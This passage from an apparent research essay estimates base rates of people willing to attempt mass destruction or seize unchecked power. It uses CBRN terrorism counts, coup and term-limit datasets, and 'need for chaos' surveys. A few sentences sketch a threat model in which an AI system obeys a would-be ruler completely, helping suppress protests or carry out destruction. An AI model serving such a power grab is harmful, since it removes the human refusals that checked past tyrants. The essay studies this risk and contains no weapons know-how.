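The total has also fallen at least once. The 2016 count was 534 events up to 2015, but Binder and Ackerman later reported 517 from data covering two more years. START must have removed or merged some records, which suggests that editing alone could easily make the total a few per cent too high or too low.

### The January 2025 edition

Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, reports 593 events in 65 countries between 1990 and June 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The United States had the most events (125), followed by Iraq (52) and Russia (50).

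Chemical agents featured in 76.9 per cent of events, biological agents in 22.3 per cent, radiological material in 9.6 per cent and attempts to get nuclear material in 3 per cent. The shares add up to more than 100 because some plotters explored several kinds. Chemical agents featured in 83.5 per cent of the attacks, and only 28 attacks used a biological agent. Every biological attack or attempt since 2011 has used a toxin, a poison that living things produce. Toxins lack the person-to-person spread that made Bostrom's biological example so much worse than his nuclear one. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009.

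Binder also sorts the events by ideology. His last column is labeled "success", but it gives the share of events that reached an attack or attempt, whether or not the attack worked.

| Ideology | Events | Attacks or attempts | Share that reached an attack or attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 70 | 35.2% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 56 | 44.4% |
| Cult | 44 | 27 | 61.4% |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 12 | 27.9% |
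| Left-wing | 41 | 28 | 68.3% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 2 | 9.1% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 22 | 100% |
| Other named ideologies | 36 | 22 | 61.1% |
| Unknown | 60 | 45 | 75.0% |
| All | 593 | 284 | 47.9% |

Islamists and ethnonationalists account for 55 per cent of the events, and most such groups want to govern a population. Cults most resemble the apocalyptic groups of the previous section, but they account for only 7 per cent of the events, and Aum was probably responsible for most of those. Binder attributes the whole surge of attacks in the early 1990s to Aum.

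Formal groups carried out 64.4 per cent of events, individuals 14.2 per cent and small independent cells 7.8 per cent. Binder puts the share with an unknown type of actor at 13.7 per cent, but he also writes that START could determine the type for 519 events, which would leave 12.5 per cent unknown. The difference is only seven events.

Binder makes a larger error on deaths. START records deaths from the agent itself in 65 of the 284 attacks, which is 22.9 per cent, not the 31.3 per cent Binder gives. Excluding the 28 attacks with uncertain death tolls raises the share to 25.4 per cent, so about three in four of the remaining attacks killed nobody. There were 546 known deaths over the whole period, about 16 a year, and at least 5,845 people were injured. Binder thinks the real numbers are probably higher.

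The number of events rose rapidly in the early 1990s and has generally declined since about 2000, with exceptions in 2005 and from 2014 to 2017. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events. A few organisations caused most of the peaks in attacks: Aum in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. A spike in 1998 comes from 22 events that the Chinese government attributed to a single group. All the attacks since 2021 took place in Ukraine or Russia.

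Some of the recent decline may disappear as START adds cases, because plots are often reported years later and its latest revisions found older events that it had missed. But late reporting cannot explain a decline that began around 2000. It is more likely that the total fell because it depends heavily on what a handful of organisations are doing, and the most active ones have lost their leaders, their territory or both.

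### From counts to rates

The database contains 593 events over 34.5 years, about 17 a year, including about eight attacks. These numbers are small compared with terrorism overall. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman's *Breaking taboos* (2023) counted 433 CBRN incidents among the 181,691 in START's Global Terrorism Database from 1970 to 2017, or one in 420. That share depends on how thoroughly researchers collected ordinary bombings and shootings. According to START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), one outside organisation collected the attacks from 1998 to March 2008 and another then took over. If the second organisation found more bombings than the first, the CBRN share would have fallen even if terrorists' behaviour had not changed.

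Counting events is also a poor way to estimate how many groups want such weapons, because a single leader's decision can produce dozens of events. Asal, Ackerman and Rethemeyer (2012) studied organisations instead in *Connections Can Be Toxic*. START's *Terrorist Groups and Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes what appears to be the same project, with a sample of 395 terrorist groups active between 1998 and 2005. Of these, 22 (5.6 per cent) had pursued or used CBRN weapons.

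START also puts the average probability for any terrorist group at "1 to 2 percent", without giving a period. If this is a yearly probability, it could agree with the count of 22 cases among 395 groups over eight years. At that rate, 22 cases would take 1,100 to 2,200 group-years, which means each group would have been active for about three to five and a half of the eight years on average. That is plausible because many terrorist groups are short-lived, but the yearly reading is only a guess about what START meant. Mistaking a yearly probability for a lifetime one would understate the problem by a factor of three or more.

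Neither figure is much evidence about sects, because the sample begins three years after the attack on the Tokyo subway, when Aum's weapons programmes were over. Aum would also have been excluded from another set of studies. Asal, Avdan and Ackerman examined 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012, and Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues (2015), in *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations*, explain that a group qualified only if it had fought a government and the fighting had killed at least 25 people in at least one year. Aum never fought a battle. The insurgents most likely to seek CBRN weapons were those that also attacked cultural sites. Asal and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to break taboos for shock value, though shock is useful only to a group that expects an audience to survive.

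For lone individuals the natural denominator is the adult population of the world. The conversion goes as follows:

1. Individuals acting alone account for 14.2 per cent of 593 events, which is 84 events.
2. The count runs from January 1990 to June 2024, which is 34.5 years.
3. On average the world had about 4.5 billion adults during that time. This is a round assumption, since the number rose throughout.
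4. Multiplying 4.5 billion by 34.5 gives about 155 billion person-years.
5. Dividing 84 by 155 billion gives about 0.54 events per billion person-years, or one event per 1.85 billion person-years.

If a different person was responsible for each of the 84 events, about one adult in 37 million would be responsible for such an event over fifty years of adult life. That rate is between the one in a million and the one in a billion that Bostrom suggested for people who would destroy a city, but the 84 events include plots that never led to an attack and attacks on only a few victims.

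Chance alone makes the 84 uncertain by about a fifth either way. The choice of whom to count makes a bigger difference. START also keeps a database of 541 identified people who sought or used CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, and 184 of them acted alone. Of those 184, 136 had criminal motives, which leaves 48 whose motive was ideological or unknown. Using 48 in place of 84 would cut the rate by almost half, while using all 184 would more than double it. Both of these counts go back to 1932, so they would need a larger denominator.

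### Why the rates may be too low

A count from public sources includes only the plots that someone noticed. If Aum had stopped after its unnoticed attack of 1990, for example, that attack might never have entered any database. Some countries also publish much more about such plots than others.

The American figures give a rough idea of how much publicity affects the count. The United States has about 5 per cent of the world's adults but 21.1 per cent of the events and 34.6 per cent of the identified individuals. Binder thinks the openness of American courts is a likelier reason for the high share of individuals than a real surplus of plotters. If openness explained the whole difference in events, the rest of the world would have as many events per adult as the United States, and the total would be about 2,500 instead of 593. That estimate may be too high, because some of the difference could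 be real, but it also leaves out plots that American police never discovered.

The count of American plots also seems to depend more on detection than the count of attacks does. Ackerman and colleagues counted 88 events in the United States up to 2013, including 47 attacks. Binder's edition has 125 events, including 49 attacks or attempts. If the two editions are comparable, 35 of the 37 additional events never got as far as an attack. An attack usually leaves victims or a crime scene, but a plot generally becomes public only if the police find it and disclose it.

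Plotters who change their minds are harder still to count. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and in at least 12 of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. An Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot in 2017, failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft and then returned to a chemical plot, which the authorities stopped. Binder thinks it possible that many people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons, though nobody has shown this. Records of those attacks would not show the earlier interest.

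Difficulty also deterred some people from trying at all. Binder finds that the people in START's data generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills, and the 2012 study also supports this explanation. According to START, organisations were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons if they were larger, had allies, or were in countries with strong ties to the world economy. Inexperienced organisations were less likely to use or attempt to use them, and religious ideology made no significant difference. These are mostly differences in means, which suggests that many smaller groups would have tried if it had been easier. However, larger groups also get more attention from journalists and police, which would produce some of the same pattern.

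START's ideological database leaves out people with criminal motives, and START has begun to count some of them separately. Its new database of criminal CBRN events contains 71 cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, in which at least 64 people died and 3,180 were injured. Individuals were responsible for 62 of the cases (87.3 per cent), or about six a year, compared with two or three a year for lone individuals in the ideological database. START regards the criminal database as only a prototype. Binder also identifies 12 individuals who each killed at least five people with CBRN agents, 203 in total, and all 12 had criminal motives. Many criminal attackers want to hurt a particular person, an employer or a business rival, but a few intend general harm. The few sophisticated biological cases were all crimes that involved insiders.

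### Why they may be too high

Most of the people in START's main database wanted something much smaller than a catastrophe. At least 122 of the 284 attacks (43 per cent) took place during an insurgency, in countries such as Afghanistan, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Ukraine. An insurgent who uses a chemical weapon against soldiers usually wants to win a war and live in the country afterwards. In the 2008 acid attack in Kandahar, Afghanistan, four young women suffered serious burns and two of them lost their sight. According to Afghan government accounts, the attackers confessed that a senior Taliban official was paying for each injured girl. All 22 anti-abortion events reached the stage of attack, which makes the category look like the most determined in the table, but its members oppose abortion rather than humanity as a whole.

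Breiger and colleagues argue that events this varied do not form one population, and they show that an average across them can mislead. In their statistical model of 175 well-documented events from 1998 to 2011, religious extremists were less likely than others to have obtained a weapon rather than only sought one. But in one cluster of events in South Asia, many of them like the Kandahar attack, religious extremists were more likely to have obtained one. Using the overall result to predict what a doomsday sect would do would mean relying partly on acid attacks and inquiries about buying nuclear fuel.

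Loose inclusion criteria add to the problem. The database counts proto-plots and discussions among group members as events, and nearly half of the events in 2016 had less than the best evidence. Repeated attacks by one group also inflate the count. The 22 events of 1998 in China make up almost 4 per cent of the database, and all come from one government's statements about one group of its opponents.

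However, NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, states that many of the 517 cases in POICN were believed to be attempts at attacks on the scale of weapons of mass destruction. If so, limited aims are less typical than the death toll suggests, since a group can intend thousands of deaths and cause none. But it gives no number for "many", and an attack with thousands of victims would still fall well short of mass destruction in the sense used here. The closest historical examples it gives are the Tokyo subway attack, the Bhopal chemical disaster of 1984, which may have been sabotage, and a poisoning by the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1996. In each case, either the perpetrators' intentions or the number of people they harmed is in doubt.

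### What remains after filtering for mass destruction

Of START's events, 65 were attacks that killed somebody. Asal and colleagues write that there have been only a handful of truly mass-casualty terrorist attacks with chemical or biological agents, depending on how they are measured. They name the Tokyo subway attack and one in Oregon in 1984 that made 751 people ill. However, counting only attacks that did harm is the wrong way to measure willingness, because it would include the subway attack but leave out Aum's more ambitious attempt in 1990.

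Filtering by intent requires the documented cases. Of the three groups that took steps towards mass destruction, only Aum falls within START's period, because RISE and Ellison's militia both date from before 1990. One group in 34.5 years is a very weak basis for a rate. If such groups appear independently and with the same chance every year, the usual 95 per cent range for the long-run average runs from one group every six years to one every 1,400 years. At the higher rate, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing one group or none in the period, and at the lower rate, the same chance of seeing at least one.

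Starting the count in 1970, when the Global Terrorism Database begins, adds the other two groups and narrows the range. Three groups in 54.5 years is one every 18 years, with a range from one every six years to one every 88. But nobody has searched the 1970s and 1980s for CBRN plots the way START has searched the years since 1990. The two added cases are known because they became famous, and others like them may be missing.

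Calculating a rate per group requires a guess at the number of groups. START's sample had 395 in eight years, so 1,000 since 1990 is a reasonable round figure. That implies one group in 1,000 attempted mass destruction, compared with one in 18 that pursued CBRN weapons of any kind. Using the second rate to measure world-ending intent would therefore overstate it by a factor of about 55. The range around the first rate is again very wide, from about one in 180 to one in 40,000.

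Even if unrecorded plots made the true number of attempts at mass destruction four times as high, it would still be far below the number of groups that sought CBRN weapons for other purposes. Among groups that tried, overcounting is therefore probably a larger error than undercounting. Correcting these errors doesn't account for people who never tried because it was too hard, and they may matter most if the means become easy to get.

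No lone individual in the documented cases got past the first stage, so the evidence so far includes no lone attempts at mass destruction. This limits how high the rate could be but does not show that it is zero.

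## Counting attempts to seize unlimited political power

Researchers know of only one group since 1990 that attempted mass destruction, which makes any rate based on it very uncertain. Attempts to seize power over a state are far easier to count. There have been hundreds since 1945, and when a ruler falls or clings to office, it rarely goes unnoticed. The difficulty is deciding which of these attempts aimed at total power and which only at a change of government.

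### Coups, self-coups and overstaying

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so those who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. The definition leaves out power grabs by sitting leaders, mass uprisings, and foreign invasions, such as the Tanzanian one that drove out Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979.

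A sitting leader who seizes more power suddenly and unlawfully carries out a self-coup. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, distinguishes self-coups from incumbent takeovers, in which a sitting leader gathers power gradually through at least partly legal steps, though he accepts that the two overlap. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use "incumbent takeover" more broadly, for any expansion of power driven by a sitting leader, whether by closing parliament or by avoiding a term limit. Term-limit evasion is an attempt to stay in office beyond the last date the constitution allows.

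Not all of these coups are attempts at illegitimate total power. Every coup breaks the rules, but some coup leaders do not want to govern. The officers who overthrew Mauritania's president in 2005 held elections and banned members of the military from standing, so their coup was a change of government rather than an attempt at total power. Powell and Thyne think it is almost impossible to establish what coup leaders want, because nearly all of them talk about democracy and freedom.

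Coup leaders' later actions are better evidence than their first statements. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* lists ten successful African coups between August 2020 and November 2025. The new rulers of Mali and Burkina Faso promised elections and did not hold them, and Niger's junta extended its "transitional" rule by at least five years. In July 2025 Mali's leader, Assimi Goïta, approved a law that gave him a five-year mandate, renewable without a vote. Classifying these men by their first broadcasts would have missed most of the attempts at lasting power.

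*Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) separates coups that change a regime from those that only change its leadership, as when one general replaces another at the head of a dictatorship. The second kind may change little for the country, but the new ruler has still broken the law to get unchecked power. He should therefore be included in a count of people willing to do so, even though his coup doesn't belong in a count of democracies lost.

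Self-coups are the clearest attempts at illegitimate total power, because a leader who closes parliament or suspends the courts both removes checks and breaks rules. Term-limit evasion is the most mixed category. Álvaro Uribe of Colombia amended the constitution to win a second term, and the Constitutional Court stopped him when he tried for a third, but he did not come close to seeking total power. Paul Biya of Cameroon did come close in 2008, when he removed term limits altogether, made the president immune from impeachment for almost anything, and used force against riots in which dozens of people died.

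### What the main datasets contain

Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 possible coups. About two in five had enough detail to match across the lists. They investigated the other 1,259 and rejected 809, often because nobody had openly tried to take power or because the event was a rebellion. In 52 of the rejected cases, the chief executive had seized power himself. Their final count was 457 attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded.

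They excluded plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They also worried that coups in countries with few Western reporters might be missing from their data. To check, they examined the alleged coups for which they had found no evidence and saw no significant pattern by region or year. This check is weak because a coup that nobody reported would not have been on any of the 14 lists.

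Powell still updates the data online. He has tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warns that larger revisions are coming. According to the dissertation *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, the dataset had 245 successful coups by 2024. That is 18 more than in 2010, or about 1.3 a year compared with 3.7 a year before then, although revisions to earlier years may account for some of the difference. African officers carried out eight coups in the three years from August 2020, a surge during a long global decline.

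The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has the largest registry, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026. It lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. The project lists nearly twice as many successful coups as Powell and Thyne, a difference too large to be explained by the few extra years it covers. It includes a wider range of events, and its list keeps growing. One update added 67 events, 47 of which the Cline Center found by checking Colpus, Chin and colleagues' dataset.

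Colpus covers the period since the Second World War and records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. The political scientist Timoneda, who uses the dataset, writes that coup-makers fail more often than not. That differs slightly from the other two datasets, but the success rate is near half in all three. Coups are therefore far more likely to succeed than any recorded attempt at mass destruction, which may be one reason people attempt them much more often.

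### Leaders who try to stay

Coups have become rarer, but this does not necessarily mean that fewer people want unchecked power, because an elected leader can seek it without a coup. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, point out that many of today's authoritarian leaders first won office in an election and keep parliaments, courts and constitutions for legitimacy.

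Versteeg and colleagues searched for every president whose last permitted term ran out between 2000 and August 2018. They found 234 such expiries in 106 countries and 60 attempts to stay, of which 40 succeeded. Leaders who had first come to power through democratic elections made 46 of the 60 attempts. Nobody simply ignored the constitution. Forty attempts relied on amending it, and the others involved:

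- asking the courts to reinterpret the limit (six attempts);
- installing a successor whom the outgoing president expected to control (six);
- writing a new constitution and claiming that earlier terms no longer counted (five);
- delaying the election (three).

The abstract of *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* puts the share of presidents who tried to evade term limits at one-third, but 60 out of 234 is 26 per cent. The share falls to 23 per cent without the six attempts that would have benefited a past or future president. Versteeg and colleagues also estimate that, excluding the strongest democracies, about half of leaders tried, which may be too high as well.

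Presidents seem to ask for as much as they think they can get. All 16 who tried to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that only very powerful presidents attempt abolition. If so, some weaker presidents would have sought more if they had expected to succeed. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay on but said he never tried because he knew he would fail. The count of 60 attempts rightly excludes him, but any count of presidents willing to overstay should include him.

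Colombia was the only country where a court stopped an attempt, and courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Popular resistance stopped most of the other failed attempts. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to their parliament buildings. A leader with an AI system able to suppress protests would have much less reason to back down.

### From events to rates

The natural denominator for a coup rate is the country-year, or one country for one year. About 12,000 country-years passed between 1950 and 2024. A country normally has one chief executive at a time, so dividing attempted self-coups and takeovers by country-years gives a rough yearly attempt rate per leader. The table uses estimates of 9,300 country-years for 1950–2010, 12,500 for 1945 to early 2026, 11,600 for 1950–2022 and 13,000 for 1918–2019.

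| Source | Event and period | Events | Share that succeeded | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | 457 | 49.7% | One per 20 country-years |
| Cline Center | Coup attempts without conspiracies, 1945–2026 | 880 | 53.6% | One per 14 country-years |
| Goldsmith | Self-coups, 1950–2022 | 147, or 237 with doubtful cases | Not given | One per 79 leader-years, or one per 49 |
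| Baturo and Tolstrup | Incumbent takeovers, 1918–2019 | 495, by 279 leaders | Not given | One per 26 leader-years |
| Versteeg and colleagues | Attempts to outstay a term limit, 2000–2018 | 60 | 67% | One per four expiring terms |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added together. Avoiding a term limit can also be an incumbent takeover, and Goldsmith drew on eight earlier datasets, while Baturo and Tolstrup drew on eleven. Goldsmith's 90 doubtful cases did not fully meet his criteria, and he says that scholars still disagree even about where and when self-coups have happened.

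Baturo and Tolstrup's 279 leaders suggest, as a rough estimate, that one national leader in ten has carried out at least one takeover. Baturo and Tolstrup don't count all the leaders in their period, but if leaders spend five years in office on average, 13,000 leader-years means about 2,600 leaders, and 279 is 11 per cent of them. The share would be 6 per cent if the average were three years and 13 per cent if it were six. Not all of the 279 sought total power. The examples include Viktor Orbán, whose party lost an election in Hungary in April 2026 and gave up office, as well as Xi Jinping, who still rules China.

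In START's data, lone individuals were responsible for one CBRN event per 1.85 billion person-years. The rate of self-coups per leader-year is more than 20 million times higher. Most of that gap reflects opportunity, since a president, unlike most people, can order soldiers to close parliament.

People who lead coups fall somewhere in between. If each country has 1,000 people with enough rank or connections to lead one, the Cline Center's 880 attempts would amount to one per 14,000 person-years. The number of potential leaders may be much larger, because not all coup leaders are generals. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) distinguish coups "from above", in which leading officers fight over power within the elite, from coups "from below" by officers of low or middle rank. Ibrahim Traoré was a captain when he took over Burkina Faso in 2022. With 10,000 potential leaders in each country, the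 rate would be one per 140,000 person-years. Counting all the world's adults instead, about 3.3 billion on average, would give one attempt per 300 million person-years.

The rate per person thus rises steeply with access. This could be because most people would take power given the chance, or because people who want power work their way into positions where they can take it. Any estimate of how many people would seize power if AI gave everyone the chance depends heavily on which explanation is right.

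### Mass killing and dominion

Some rulers kill on a very large scale to keep or use their power. Political scientists commonly define a mass killing as one in which armed forces deliberately kill at least 1,000 civilians from a particular group within about a year. By that definition, governments have begun roughly one or two mass killings a year since 1945, or about one in every 100 country-years. This is close to the rate of self-coups, though the figure is accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

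Few of these governments wanted mass destruction in the sense used here. They were usually trying to defeat a rebellion, terrorise opponents or get rid of a minority, and they expected to govern everyone else. A thousand deaths is also about a millionth of Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation. The rate of mass killing is evidence of how readily rulers will kill for power, but almost no evidence of how many would destroy the world.

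Rulers who sought dominion over a continent or the world are much rarer. Hitler is the clearest case since 1918. Japan's wartime leaders, who tried to dominate East Asia, are arguably a second, though they acted as a group. Counting only Hitler, one case among about 2,600 leaders gives a 95 per cent range from about one in 470 to one in 100,000. But most of those leaders governed countries that lacked the means to conquer a continent. If there were about six great powers at any time, they had something like 120 leaders over the period. One in 120 is more than twenty times the rate for all leaders, although this estimate also depends on a single case.

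Hitler's last weeks also show that someone who seeks power may come to prefer ruin to defeat. On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies already across the Rhine, he ordered the destruction of the transport, communications, industry and supplies on German territory that the enemy might use, though Germans would need them to survive after the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, worked to block the order, and army commanders and local officials left much of it undone. Speer later recalled Hitler telling him that there was no need to consider what the German people would require, because they had proved the weaker nation. Much of this account comes from Speer, who had good reason after the war to present himself as having resisted, but the order itself survives.

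Hitler turned against Germany only when he could no longer rule it, much as Asahara turned to mass killing after voters had rejected him. Some people who would use an AI system to seek total power might therefore use it to cause destruction if they began to lose. Hitler's order failed largely because the people who had to carry it out wanted to go on living in Germany. An AI system that obeyed its principal completely would not have that reason to refuse.

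### Whether malevolent people rise more often

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann argue that people with malevolent personalities often reach power. They define malevolence by four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Everyone has these traits to some degree, but Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for extreme cases, such as a person who enjoys watching torture or would kill former friends to strengthen their own position.

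People with these traits, especially the first two, tend to be obsessed with power and fame, so they are more likely to compete for them. The traits may also help them win, since a manipulative candidate can charm and deceive rivals. If both are true, malevolent people will be more common among leaders than in the population. Althaus and Baumann write only that such people "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. Their historical cases include Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot.

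They also raise several of the objections. Judging the personality of someone long dead is difficult. Historians and journalists may see more signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than personality does. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* adds that the most dangerous people probably never receive a diagnosis, because they control their impulses well enough to stay out of prison and away from therapists. Many dictators successfully posed as selfless visionaries. The claim is therefore hard to test, because the people who matter most are the most likely to escape measurement. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile of the problem for people choosing careers, concludes that the problem's size is unclear and that very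 little work exists on it.

The rival explanation is that institutions, grievances and fear cause most seizures of power, and the distribution of coups supports it. Powell and Thyne counted 169 attempts in Africa and 12 in Europe between 1950 and 2010. Their data include 19 attempts in 1966 and two in 2017. Personalities cannot differ that much between continents, or have changed that much in fifty years. Chin and colleagues find that poverty predicts coups that change a regime, but not those that only reshuffle its leaders. According to allAfrica (2026), coup-makers tend to justify themselves by citing economic mismanagement, falling living standards or political instability. These statements are self-serving, but they would not win over other soldiers if the complaints were plainly false.

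Succession rules affect how much rulers and their rivals fear each other. Versteeg and colleagues explain that term limits reassure ambitious politicians in an autocracy that their turn may come. Without term limits, a rival has no guarantee that the ruler will ever leave and may conclude that only a coup will bring him to power. The ruler also has reason to strike first. Timoneda finds that coups can give dictators an opening to concentrate power, whereas failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil war do not.

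These findings explain when and where people seize power better than they explain who does it. Where a coup is possible, a ruthless officer may still be the one who leads it, and a ruler's character may affect how many people die afterwards. Althaus and Baumann note that Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain rose within autocratic systems but used their power comparatively well.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of adults and 5 per cent of national leaders are malevolent in this extreme sense. If 10 per cent of leaders carry out a takeover, malevolent leaders could account for at most half of them, even if every malevolent leader carried one out. Unless extreme malevolence is far more common among leaders than that, many takeovers must be carried out by people with less unusual personalities, whom a survey counting sadists or psychopaths would miss.

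### From leaders to ordinary people

The rate at which leaders try to take total power could overstate ordinary people's willingness to do so, for at least three reasons. Leaders have usually spent years competing for office, which most people never want to do. They often have something to lose by leaving, such as protection from prosecution, and supporters whose jobs depend on them may press them to stay. They can also take power gradually, each step only a little worse than the last, while telling themselves that the country needs them.

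The rate could also understate willingness, because the datasets include only leaders who acted. Rawlings shows that a leader can want more power but hold back because the attempt would fail. An AI capable of a takeover would remove much of that restraint. It would also give the option of seizing power to people who never sought office because they thought they had no chance, and who may far outnumber politicians.

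If one leader in ten would take unchecked power, and leaders are ten times as likely to do so as other people, then one adult in 100 would be willing. If leaders are a hundred times as likely, the figure is one in 1,000, and if they are a thousand times as likely, it is one in 10,000. Even that is a far larger share than the one in 37 million that START's data imply for lone CBRN events over fifty years of adult life. These estimates depend on the multiplier, which is a guess. The leaders' rate also mostly concerns power over one country, and someone who would take that may not want to rule the world.

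Some leaders reached office without much ambition, such as hereditary monarchs and deputies who took over only because the leader died, and their records could narrow the guess. If they remove checks on their power about as often as leaders who sought it, opportunity must matter more than selection, and ordinary people might behave much the same. If they do so far less often, the rate among leaders overall mostly reflects the kind of person who seeks office. The comparison would be imperfect, since an heir grows up expecting to rule and a deputy is usually a politician too. But Baturo and Tolstrup's dataset already records which leaders carried out takeovers, so a researcher would mainly need to add how each one came to power.

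## What surveys and personality measures can add

Datasets of coups and plots include only people who acted. Jerry Rawlings wanted to stay on as Ghana's president but never tried to, and he appears in the literature only because he admitted it. Surveys could in principle estimate how many people are willing but have never made an attempt, including those who have never said so. But researchers have mostly asked about related attitudes, such as whether society should burn or whether the respondent would enjoy seeing somebody suffer. The shares who say yes are thousands of times too high to be estimates of how many people would act.

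### The need for chaos

Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define the need for chaos as a wish to tear down the existing order so that society can start afresh. The three political scientists wanted to explain why some people spread damaging rumours about politicians of every party, including their own. They argue that people who crave dominance but feel denied status may find upsetting the whole hierarchy more attractive than climbing it. On this account, high scorers hope to gain from the chaos, which makes them more like would-be rulers than like Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would accept their own ruin.

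The scale has seven statements, which respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Petersen and colleagues developed it with 1,004 American adults and used it in eight American surveys between 2018 and 2022, with 10,921 participants in all. In the first survey, the average score was equivalent to about 2 out of 7.

Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, asked 12,250 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to rate the same statements. They used a statistical method to group respondents by the pattern of their answers, and settled on four groups. The table gives each group's average rating. The last column comes from Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, who surveyed 817 German speakers through an online panel.

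| Statement, shortened | Low Chaos | Rebuilders | Medium Chaos | High Chaos | German speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I get a kick out of natural disasters abroad | 1.15 | 2.06 | 3.54 | 6.05 | 1.45 |
| I fantasise about a disaster killing most of humanity so that a few can start again | 1.30 | 3.48 | 3.70 | 6.09 | 1.60 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 1.20 | 3.90 | 3.69 | 6.11 | 1.48 |
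| Our institutions: "just let them all burn" | 1.80 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 5.90 | 1.83 |
| We must tear down our social institutions and start over | 2.26 | 4.34 | 3.92 | 5.69 | 1.83 |
| I need chaos around me, or life is boring | 1.43 | 2.49 | 3.69 | 5.99 | 1.80 |
| Sometimes I feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.07 | 1.29 | 4.14 | 6.57 | 1.41 |

Between 60 and 70 per cent of people in each country were in the Low Chaos group. Rebuilders, who wanted to tear institutions down but took little pleasure in destruction, ranged from 8 per cent in Canada to 13 per cent in Britain. The High Chaos group made up 3 per cent of the British sample, 5 per cent of the American, 8 per cent of the Australian and 10 per cent of the Canadian.

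Only the statement about a disaster mentions the death of most of humanity. It resembles what RISE planned in 1972, except that a natural disaster causes the deaths and the respondent only has to fantasise about it.

There are reasons to doubt that the High Chaos group, three to ten per cent of respondents, meant what it said. Agreeing with each of the seven statements indicates a desire for chaos, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement end up in this group. Arceneaux and colleagues compared the groups' opinions on the same six political questions in the United States and Britain. In all twelve comparisons, the High Chaos group agreed more than the Low Chaos group did, after adjustment for ideology. American members were more likely to want an end to immigration and also more likely to say that the death penalty is never justified. A few people hold both views, but a habit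 of agreeing would produce the same result. That habit can't explain everything, because British members of the group rated themselves less likely to vote than Low Chaos respondents did, and more likely to join an illegal protest.

The differences between countries may also come from the survey panels. YouGov ran the American and British surveys, where the High Chaos group was small, and another company ran the Canadian and Australian ones, where it was two or three times as large. Companies recruit and screen their panels differently.

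Petersen and colleagues added two statements in favour of order so that people who habitually agreed with everything would no longer get extreme scores. The distribution of scores barely changed, which they found reassuring. But in German data, Bertrams and Krispenz found that the two added statements were only slightly related to the other seven and seemed to measure a liking for order instead. This makes the unchanged distribution less reassuring.

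### Polls on letting it all burn

Pollsters have since borrowed single statements from the scale. In September 2024 the McCourtney Institute for Democracy asked 1,000 American adults about one of them, "just let them all burn". Five per cent agreed strongly and 16 per cent somewhat, a result MPR News reported in *Poll: American institutions? 1 in 5 say 'let them burn'*. Nearly a third of adults in Generation Z agreed, compared with 13 per cent of baby boomers. Seven per cent of men agreed strongly, compared with 3 per cent of women. Penn State, where the institute is based, reports that 31 per cent of people who had been to a protest or rally in the previous six months agreed.

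Five months later, 29 per cent agreed with nearly the same words, according to Verasight's *More reject than embrace the urge to let U.S. institutions 'all burn'* (2025). Americans may have become angrier in the meantime, but Verasight recruited its 1,000 respondents differently and used a seven-point scale, so we can't tell how much opinion changed. Another 28 per cent chose the middle of the scale, so counting everyone who did not disagree would give 57 per cent. The figure of about 40 per cent often quoted alongside the early need-for-chaos research also includes people who "did not disagree", according to the podcast notes to Elwood's *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?* (2021).

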